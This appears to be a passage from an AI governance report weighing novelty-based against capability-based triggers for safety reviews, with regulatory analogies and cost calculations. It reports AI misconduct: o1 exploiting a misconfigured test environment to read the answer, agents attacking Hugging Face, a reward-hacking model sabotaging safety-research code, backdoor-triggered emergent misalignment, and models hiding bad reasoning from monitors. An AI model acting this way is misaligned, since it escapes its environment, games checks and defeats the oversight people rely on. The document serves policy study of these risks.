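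A critic replies that the evidence would come too late. By then the company would have spent heavily on the model, and its staff would want to interpret an unclear result favourably. Changing the architecture would mean retraining the model from scratch. The tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for, whereas reading the model's reasoning can reveal others.

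The critic argues that a new architecture might do little at first but make hidden reasoning improve faster with each generation. Suppose hidden reasoning ability grows by 20 percent per generation under the old design and 40 percent under the new one. After one generation, the new design is only 17 percent ahead (1.4 ÷ 1.2), which a noisy test could easily miss. After four generations, it is 85 percent ahead (1.4⁴ ÷ 1.2⁴), and the company may have built everything around it.

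The critic would combine both kinds of commitment, which seems right. A limit on architecture applies before training, when changing course is easy, and a test of the finished model can catch losses unrelated to architecture.

Such a limit needs a definition that companies can't easily dispute. Redwood Research has adapted a measure called opaque serial depth, roughly the longest sequence of computing steps a model can take without writing any of them in readable text. For example, if a 100-layer model ran 50 of its layers three times and the rest once, its effective depth would be 200 (50 + 3 × 50), twice the depth of the same model without loops. Redwood Research also wants companies to report regularly how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow and to have outsiders verify the information.

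Whether companies would accept a limit depends on how much it costs them to keep reasoning readable, which IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the "monitorability tax". If unreadable reasoning becomes much cheaper, a company that keeps a promise to avoid it could lose customers to one that made no such promise, and voluntary agreements might not hold.

### Treaty limits on research

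The furthest-reaching proposal is a worldwide treaty, drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban large training runs and restrict research that could make smaller runs dangerous. The restricted research includes work on training methods that greatly increase general capability or reduce the compute it takes, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips.

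An international body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

This is mainly an anticipated-outcome trigger, since officials would have to judge whether research would advance AI towards superintelligence. But the proposal also contains a pure novelty trigger. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and would treat any novel method as evidence of restricted research. A whitelist would avoid arguments about whether a method is different enough to count as new, because any unlisted method would.

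Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. Their draft would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 advanced chips. If the trend continued for three years, less than one such chip could do what 16 do now (16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6), and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps, and one estimate is that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about 1.8 years of progress at the usual rate (ln 7.2 ÷ ln 3).

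The draft cites American precedents. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, and until 1996 the government used arms-export rules to limit the spread of cryptography. The limits on cryptography also had a drawback, because the same techniques protect ordinary communications. Enforcement would be easier if, as Scher and colleagues estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

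### Would a novelty trigger have caught reasoning models?

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after using RL to train it to work through problems in a long chain of thought. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and the full o1 model solved 74 percent with one attempt at each.

Whether a novelty trigger would have fired depends on the definition of novelty. As far as outsiders know, the architecture was not new. Developers had used RL on chatbots for years, and users had been asking models to think step by step since 2022. A reviewer who checked each component separately could have called them all familiar.

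A rule based on the training signal could require a review before the first large run with a new kind of reward. Such a rule would have applied to reasoning models months before their release. Korbak and colleagues explain that nearly all the pressure on earlier chatbots' behaviour came from text that people had written or judged. Reasoning models instead learn largely from whether their final answers are correct.

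Based on its capability tests, OpenAI rated o1-preview a medium risk for biological and other weapons, up from low for GPT-4o. A medium rating still allowed release. Under a novelty-based trigger, reviewers could have asked what else a model might learn when developers reward only results.

OpenAI's system card for o1 had already described a warning sign. During a cybersecurity test, the computer that o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, used it to launch a new copy of the target and read the answer from there. If a review had led OpenAI to isolate its tests better in 2024, that might have prevented the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though this is speculation.

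Delaying the method itself would have helped less. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with downloadable weights, in January 2025, about four months after o1-preview, so a pause at OpenAI alone could not have delayed the method for long. It would also have delayed a useful safety tool, because reasoning models produce the chains of thought that developers now monitor.

A review could have done more to protect that tool from the start. DeepSeek found that an early version of its model mixed languages and produced text that was hard to read, so it rewarded the model for keeping to one language to help users. At the time, nobody had an agreed way to check whether such a reward made the model's reasoning less honest.

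### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

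Betley and colleagues also trained one model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a computer-security class. Both behaved normally, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The model that did change seems to have learned something broader from examples in which the assistant harmed a user who trusted it.

Later work suggested that the effect was not limited to one experiment. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced it in models with only half a billion parameters, far too small to approach any dangerous-capability threshold. The same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it with RL on coding tasks from the company's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 percent of trials.

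A trigger based only on capability misses such changes because they can happen without the model gaining any ability. GPT-4o could already write insecure code, but its propensity to harm people changed. A company that repeats its tests only when a model becomes more capable would have no reason to test the model again.

Many novelty triggers would also have missed the change. Companies fine-tune models all the time, and 6,000 examples is an ordinary amount of data. Only a trigger based on the content of the data, or one that applied to every fine-tuning run, would have fired.

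Applying it to every run is practical if it requires only a quick check of behaviour. If 20 percent of a model's answers to a set of questions are misaligned, a tester who samples 14 answers has a better than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer (1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96). At a rate of 1 percent, the tester would need about 300. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It also gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing.

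### What could count as new

The two cases suggest that a novelty trigger for AI has to name the differences that matter. At least seven kinds could be relevant:

| What changes | Example | What could set off a review |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers that run several times before the model writes anything | Opaque depth more than twice that of a reviewed model |
| Training signal | Rewards for correct final answers after long reasoning | A new source of reward, or a scoring process that sees the reasoning |
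| Data | Examples in which the assistant harms the user | A new kind of fine-tuning data |
| Tools and access | Control of other software or of a company's computers | Any new permission |
| Scale of use | Many more users, or much longer tasks | Growth by a set multiple since the last review |
| Combination of agents | Agents that can send each other messages | A new channel between agents, or many more agents |
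| Who does the research | AI agents that design and run the experiments | Agents doing most of the work |

The first three concern how developers make a model, the next three concern how people use it, and the last concerns the company. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to recognise the last: the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. At that point, they argue, staff should still thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models. But they describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

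A developer could stay within the limit on each row and still create something unfamiliar by changing several at once. For example, a rule triggered by a threefold increase in any one row would not apply to a model that ran twice as long with twice as many agents and twice as many tools. Reviewers could multiply the increases, which here gives a factor of eight, but the choice of formula would be fairly arbitrary because nobody knows how these risks combine.

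### Objections

Researchers try new ideas constantly, and most are harmless, so reviewing each one would slow research for little benefit. A rule can avoid most of these reviews by applying only when a developer moves a new method into frontier training. If a company tried 1,000 ideas in small experiments each year and adopted 20 for its main models, it would need 20 reviews instead of 1,000. This approach assumes that the small experiments are themselves safe, which is reasonable for small models but less so for the most capable ones. Another option is to apply the rule whether or not a method is new. OpenAI took this approach when it called for safety documentation before every frontier RL run.

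Secrecy is harder to deal with, because companies treat their methods as trade secrets. Developers could still disclose a method confidentially to a regulator or an outside reviewer. The EU already has a channel for this, since providers send their report under the code of practice to the AI Office. Confidential disclosure does not help if a company conceals the method from the regulator too. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers, which may be realistic for a treaty but is a lot to set up for an ordinary safety rule.

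Companies could also describe a new method as an old one. Raschka traces looped transformers back to a 2018 design, so a developer could truthfully call recurrent depth an eight-year-old idea even if nobody had used it in a frontier model. A rule based on a measured quantity leaves less room for this, especially if it compares that quantity with a fixed baseline. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 uses such a baseline, which prevents the drift seen with medical devices. But a limit on depth would not stop a company from making the reasoning less readable in some other way.

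The objection that scaling a familiar method can be dangerous is largely correct. OpenAI says it is concerned that readable reasoning may be fragile even to "continued scaling of existing algorithms". A rule can treat a large increase in scale as new, but it then works much like a compute threshold. If more of the same training gradually makes a model able to help someone make a weapon, developers will need capability tests to notice.

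Safety research also produces new methods. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes additional training that makes a model's reasoning more informative about what it will do and restores much of the readability lost through other training. A strict whitelist would hold this method back along with harmful ones. Reviewers could approve it quickly if small-scale tests showed that it worked, but they should not exempt a method just because its purpose is safety. For example, OpenAI's experiments showed that rewarding a model for well-behaved thoughts, which sounds like a safety measure, can teach the model to hide bad ones.

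## How the two kinds of trigger fail, compared

Reviewers who apply a novelty trigger may hold back a useful safety method, while a developer that relies on a capability trigger may miss a change in a model's behaviour. The table compares the main cases, including those that mix the two kinds.

| Case | Miss | False alarm | When it fires | Who decides | How people can evade it | What people learn | How the precaution ends |
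|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human dose of a drug (novelty) | Harm after later doses, as in Rennes | Drugs harmless at any sensible dose | Before the first dose | National regulator | With difficulty, since hospitals would notice | How people react to each dose | In steps, as volunteers tolerate each dose |
| Gain-of-function rules (anticipated outcome) | Mousepox, if nobody forecast the result | Probably many of the 40 paused projects | Before the experiment, or when a result looks dangerous | Researcher first, then institution and officials | Attesting that the work is outside the rules | Little about experiments that never happen | A review clears the work; banned work has no end point |
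| EU rules on modified crops (novelty, now mixed) | Harmful plants from ordinary breeding | Gene-edited plants as safe as ordinary ones | Before growing or sale | EU regulators | Not declaring an edit that no laboratory can identify | The risks of each assessed plant | Lawmakers change the rules |
| Medical-device clearance (novelty) | The ASR XL hip | New but harmless devices | Before sale | FDA, using the maker's comparison | Choosing a convenient predicate | Little, unless a registry tracks patients | FDA moves the device type to a lower class |
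| Changed aircraft designs (novelty) | MCAS on the 737 MAX | Harmless changes that need a long review | Before certification | FAA, with the manufacturer's staff | Calling a new function an old one | How the parts behave, but not always the whole | FAA certifies the design |
| Anthropic's thresholds (capability) | Cyberattack ability, which had no threshold | Possibly the safeguards on Opus 4 | After tests, or on a forecast | Anthropic | Testing weakly or rewriting the threshold | What models can do and what safeguards cost | No stated end for the weapons protections |
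| OpenAI's thresholds (capability) | The agents that attacked Hugging Face | None known at the Critical level | During development or before release | OpenAI | Setting the standard after reaching the threshold | Which flaws a model can exploit | Leaders judge the safeguards good enough |
| Compute thresholds in law (proxy) | Efficient or distilled models | Large models behind the frontier | Before or during training | Lawmakers set it; developers count | Training just below the threshold | Who is training large models | Rebuttal in the EU; none in California or New York |
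| EU "similarly safe" exemption (mixed) | A more capable model with the same saturated score | A harmless model that scores slightly higher | Before release | Provider, subject to the AI Office | Calling each gain minor | Little, outside the AI Office | The model qualifies as similar |

The two kinds of trigger tend to miss different dangers. Under novelty-based triggers, DePuy's hip implant and Boeing's flight-control software received lighter scrutiny because they seemed familiar. Among capability-based triggers, Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's strictest one did not apply to the models that attacked Hugging Face. Using both kinds might therefore catch more dangers, but it would also cause more false alarms.

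### When a second trigger is worth having

In a hypothetical set of 200 training runs, 4 are dangerous. A novelty trigger flags 60 runs and a capability trigger flags 10, and each catches 3 of the dangerous ones. Both therefore miss one dangerous run, but the novelty trigger produces 57 false alarms and the capability trigger produces 7.

Suppose the two triggers' errors are independent. Each misses a quarter of the dangerous runs, so the chance that both miss a given dangerous run is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If the developer takes precautions when either trigger fires, it can expect to miss 4 × 1/16 = 0.25 dangerous runs. About 2 harmless runs set off both triggers (57 × 7 ÷ 196), so the developer can expect about 57 + 7 − 2 = 62 false alarms.

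If the developer acts only when both triggers fire, about 2 false alarms remain. But a dangerous run sets off both with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so the developer can expect to miss 4 × 7/16 = 1.75 of the 4 dangerous runs.

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost M:

| Rule | False alarms | Expected misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 57 | 1 | 57 + M |
| Capability alone | 7 | 1 | 7 + M |
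| Act when either fires | about 62 | 0.25 | 62 + 0.25M |
| Act only when both fire | about 2 | 1.75 | 2 + 1.75M |

Acting when either trigger fires leads to a smaller loss than using the capability trigger alone if 62 + 0.25M is less than 7 + M, which is true when M is above about 73. Requiring both triggers to fire leads to the smallest loss when M is below about 7, and using the capability trigger alone does when M is between about 7 and 73.

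M depends on the cost of the safeguards as well as the size of the disaster. Suppose a missed run has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the precaution is a delay that costs $100 million, M is 10 and the developer should use the capability trigger alone. If the precaution is extra monitoring that costs $5 million, M is 200 and the developer should act when either trigger fires.

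The second trigger has no benefit if both triggers miss the same run. If c is the expected number of dangerous runs that both miss, acting on either trigger becomes worthwhile when M exceeds 55 ÷ (1 − c). That threshold is 73 if the errors are independent (c = 0.25), 110 at c = 0.5, and 550 at c = 0.9. At c = 1, the developer still misses one run but has 62 false alarms instead of 7, so adding the novelty trigger makes things worse for any value of M.

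How much the two triggers' errors overlap depends on what causes them. If a capability test fails because the model works in a new way, a novelty trigger has a good chance of catching the run. But a developer that tests carelessly may also describe its methods carelessly, so both triggers could fail together. A regulator can reduce this overlap by having different people make the two judgments from different evidence.

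### What developers gain by avoiding a trigger

Under a novelty trigger, a company saves time and money by calling its product familiar, as Boeing did. The trigger can also protect old products from safer new ones. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes how American agencies usually screen new products but set standards for old ones. Under screening, the company has to prove that its product is acceptable, and the agency can refuse permission just because it doesn't know enough. To set a standard, the agency generally needs evidence of harm. In Huber's example, a pesticide needs $20 million of tests. A manufacturer that expects to earn only $19 million from it will never submit it for approval, even if it is completely safe.

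Coal power stations show how large this effect can be. A 1977 American law effectively required large new boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, but exempted existing boilers unless their owners substantially modified them. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler could cost $25 million to $150 million. Lawmakers expected owners to retire the old boilers after about 30 years, yet more than 40 percent of those active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

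In *Still your grandfather's boiler* (2022), Bialek, Gregory and colleagues estimate that the exemption made old boilers run about 800 more hours a year and raised their chance of surviving each year by 1.5 percentage points. If 1.8 percent of boilers would otherwise close each year, a 1.5-point drop to 0.3 percent would raise the share still running after 30 years from 58 to 91 percent.

AI developers replace their models much faster than power companies replace boilers, so a novelty trigger probably wouldn't preserve an old method for decades. But developers might put more compute into a familiar method to avoid a review of a new one, even if the new one would be easier to monitor. Preventing this requires a separate safety standard for familiar methods.

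A company may also prefer to let a competitor go first. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in regulatory approval than later ones. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the delay may have come mainly from being first.

A capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look too closely for dangerous abilities, because a company that finds one has to pay for safeguards, which can be expensive. OpenAI's expanded monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties will give developers an incentive not to investigate or disclose those properties. Outside testers may face a similar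 pressure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that AI companies might be more willing to work with testers whose evaluations are easier to pass.

Developers can also exploit errors in a test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models regulation as a statistical test with a publicly known error rate and considers how designers would respond to it. Suppose a test passes a dangerous model a quarter of the time, as the capability trigger does in the invented example. If the errors were independent, a developer that took the test three times and reported only the best result would pass 58 percent of the time (1 − 0.75³). Requiring developers to report every attempt would remove much of this advantage.

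A developer may also delay the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. If the rule requires a test only before release, the developer can use the model internally for months without finding out whether it has crossed a threshold.

A company that writes its own trigger can also change it. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises they had made in the past two years. But some revisions have made the rules more cautious. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided to require a positive argument that a model was below each threshold.

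### Who decides that the danger is over

A novelty trigger should stop firing once people have enough experience, but someone has to decide when that is. The FAA's rocket guidance uses a flight count. For medical devices, the FDA puts markedly new types in its strictest class and may move them to a lower one as evidence accumulates. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) reports that moving contact lenses to a lower class took nearly a decade, largely because the FDA was relying on manufacturers' proprietary data.

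Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved to a less strict regulatory class with similar types that it had not moved. When devices moved from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to the comparison groups, with no statistically significant rise in serious adverse events. When devices moved from the middle class to the lowest, serious adverse events fell. One likely reason is that manufacturers lost a legal defence against injury claims, so unsafe products could cost them more. The improvement was mainly among larger firms, which can't escape big claims through bankruptcy as easily as small ones.

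This is good evidence for lifting precautions from mature products. Rogers cautions that lifting them earlier, while people are still discovering how a device fails, can increase the risk. AI developers change their methods so often that a method may become obsolete before anyone has learned how it fails.

A dangerous ability doesn't wear off, but the precautions against it can still end if the original measurement proves wrong or people become better protected. For example, Karnofsky suggests that early cases of AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to invest in better detection, which would reduce the potential damage. A developer could state in advance, for instance, that it will lift restrictions on a model's cyber abilities once the model can no longer break into a fixed set of well-protected systems.

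Outsiders can't always tell which models a capability-based trigger covers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set a classified threshold of cyber ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the process in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

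De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* instead proposes making vetting mandatory for the most powerful models and forbidding the release of any that fail. It also warns that the government's testing centre, which has a budget of $15 million, can't reliably assess them all.

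A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model is still dangerous after the deadline passes. Allowing release by default at that point therefore makes more sense for a model much like those already in use than for one whose tests were inconclusive.

### Novelty to set the tests, capability to set the safeguards

The most promising combination uses novelty to decide how thoroughly to test a model and capability to decide which safeguards it needs. A model built by a familiar method would get the standard tests. A model built by a new method would get longer trials, more elicitation and outside testers, but it would get burdensome safeguards only if those tests showed a reason for them. The amount of testing can also rise gradually with how much the method has changed. This is useful because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, most risks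 vary continuously while thresholds are sharp cutoffs.

Giving runs flagged as novel an extra test is often cheaper than taking full precautions whenever either trigger fires. Suppose that in the invented example each of the 60 runs flagged as novel gets an extra test that costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, so that all 60 tests cost as much as 6 false alarms. The tests cause 2 more false alarms and catch two-thirds of the dangerous runs that the novelty trigger flagged and the ordinary tests missed.

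If the errors are independent, there are 0.75 such runs on average, so the extra tests catch 0.5 of them. The total cost is then 15 + 0.5M. This is lower than the cost of using the capability trigger alone once M exceeds 16, instead of 73. Taking full precautions when either trigger fires becomes cheaper only when M exceeds about 188.

Regulators can also use novelty to decide when to recheck a proxy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs while progress came mainly from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A new training method can make those predictions unreliable.

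*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to adjust compute thresholds over time but opposes making them the main trigger for a pause, because they can't detect unknown kinds of failure. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly accepts compute as a first screen but not as a way to govern a model after training.

The extra tests should fit the change that prompted them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly on general benchmarks. If a developer adds unusual biological data to the training set, testing the system on more mathematics questions won't reveal much about the risk.

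### Precaution until someone accepts a safety argument

A stricter design applies precautions to every frontier model until a reviewer accepts an argument that the model doesn't need them. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before each large training run comes close to this. Under this design, developers gain nothing from weak tests, because an inconclusive result leaves the precautions in place. But as a form of screening, it has the drawbacks that Huber describes, and a small company might give up on a harmless model because it can't afford to make the case.

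To apply the limit on consecutive actions that Osogami proposes for AI agents, a developer could tell a regulator which actions an agent may take, what the limit is, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. If several agents worked together, the limit would apply to their combined actions. Each extension of the limit would need new evidence, so a series of small extensions is less likely to gradually become dangerous than a chain of medical devices that nobody tests again.

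The number of test runs needed depends heavily on the size of each step. Suppose a regulator wants about 3,000 failure-free runs at each length, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Raising the limit from 10 actions to 1,000 one action at a time would take 990 rounds and nearly 3 million runs. Doubling the limit each time would take seven rounds and 21,000 runs, but each round would let the agent go much further beyond its record.

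Neither schedule would catch an agent that behaves well until a particular date or recognises when someone is testing it, two possibilities that Osogami acknowledges.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build AI models, which would avoid much of the argument about which models to cover. Their sample wording applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

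One argument for basing rules on a company's spending is that spending changes more slowly than the company's models do. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little compute to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in a Californian bill from 2024. A rule based on spending could have covered its developer anyway. It could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret algorithm, sabotage by an employee or the combined behaviour of many small models.

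Under this approach, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities it had found in its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

Companies might try to evade the rule by dividing their spending among related firms. Three such firms could each spend $400 million and stay below the threshold, even though their combined spending would exceed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

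They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to many smaller developers. In that case, they think the rule would still be necessary for the largest companies but might not be enough. They admit they don't have a very good answer for smaller developers, although they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient.

Regulating developers also does not determine which precautions each model needs. The duty to disclose decisions that are likely to increase capability is an anticipated-outcome trigger, so someone still has to forecast their effect. Spending is therefore a good way for a regulator to decide which companies to watch, but it will still need novelty and capability triggers to decide when those companies must take more precautions.

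### The case for relying on one kind alone

Someone could accept all this and still prefer capability triggers alone, because a model can't help build a weapon if it lacks the ability, however new its design. In the invented example, adding the novelty trigger reduces expected misses from 1 to 0.25 but causes 55 more false alarms. If the developer could achieve the same reduction by spending the money those false alarms would cost on better tests, it wouldn't need the novelty trigger.

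Better tests would help with dangers that testers can name, but not necessarily with others. For example, a more accurate measurement of GPT-4o's abilities would not have revealed its misalignment after training on insecure code. Testers also need a way to decide where to look for unfamiliar failures, and a recent change in how the developer built or used the model is a sensible place to start.

The argument for using only novelty triggers is that they don't depend on a test that a developer may run badly or a model may detect. They can also apply before a model exists, when it is easier to change plans. Drug regulators rely on such a trigger, and severe incidents in first-in-human trials are very rare.

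Drug regulators use test results to decide how much of a drug a volunteer may safely take. An AI developer with no measure of capability would have to guess whether a new model needed safeguards against weapons misuse, cyberattacks or neither. The developer could also miss a danger from using a familiar method at a larger scale, unless the novelty-based trigger counted the increase in scale as new.
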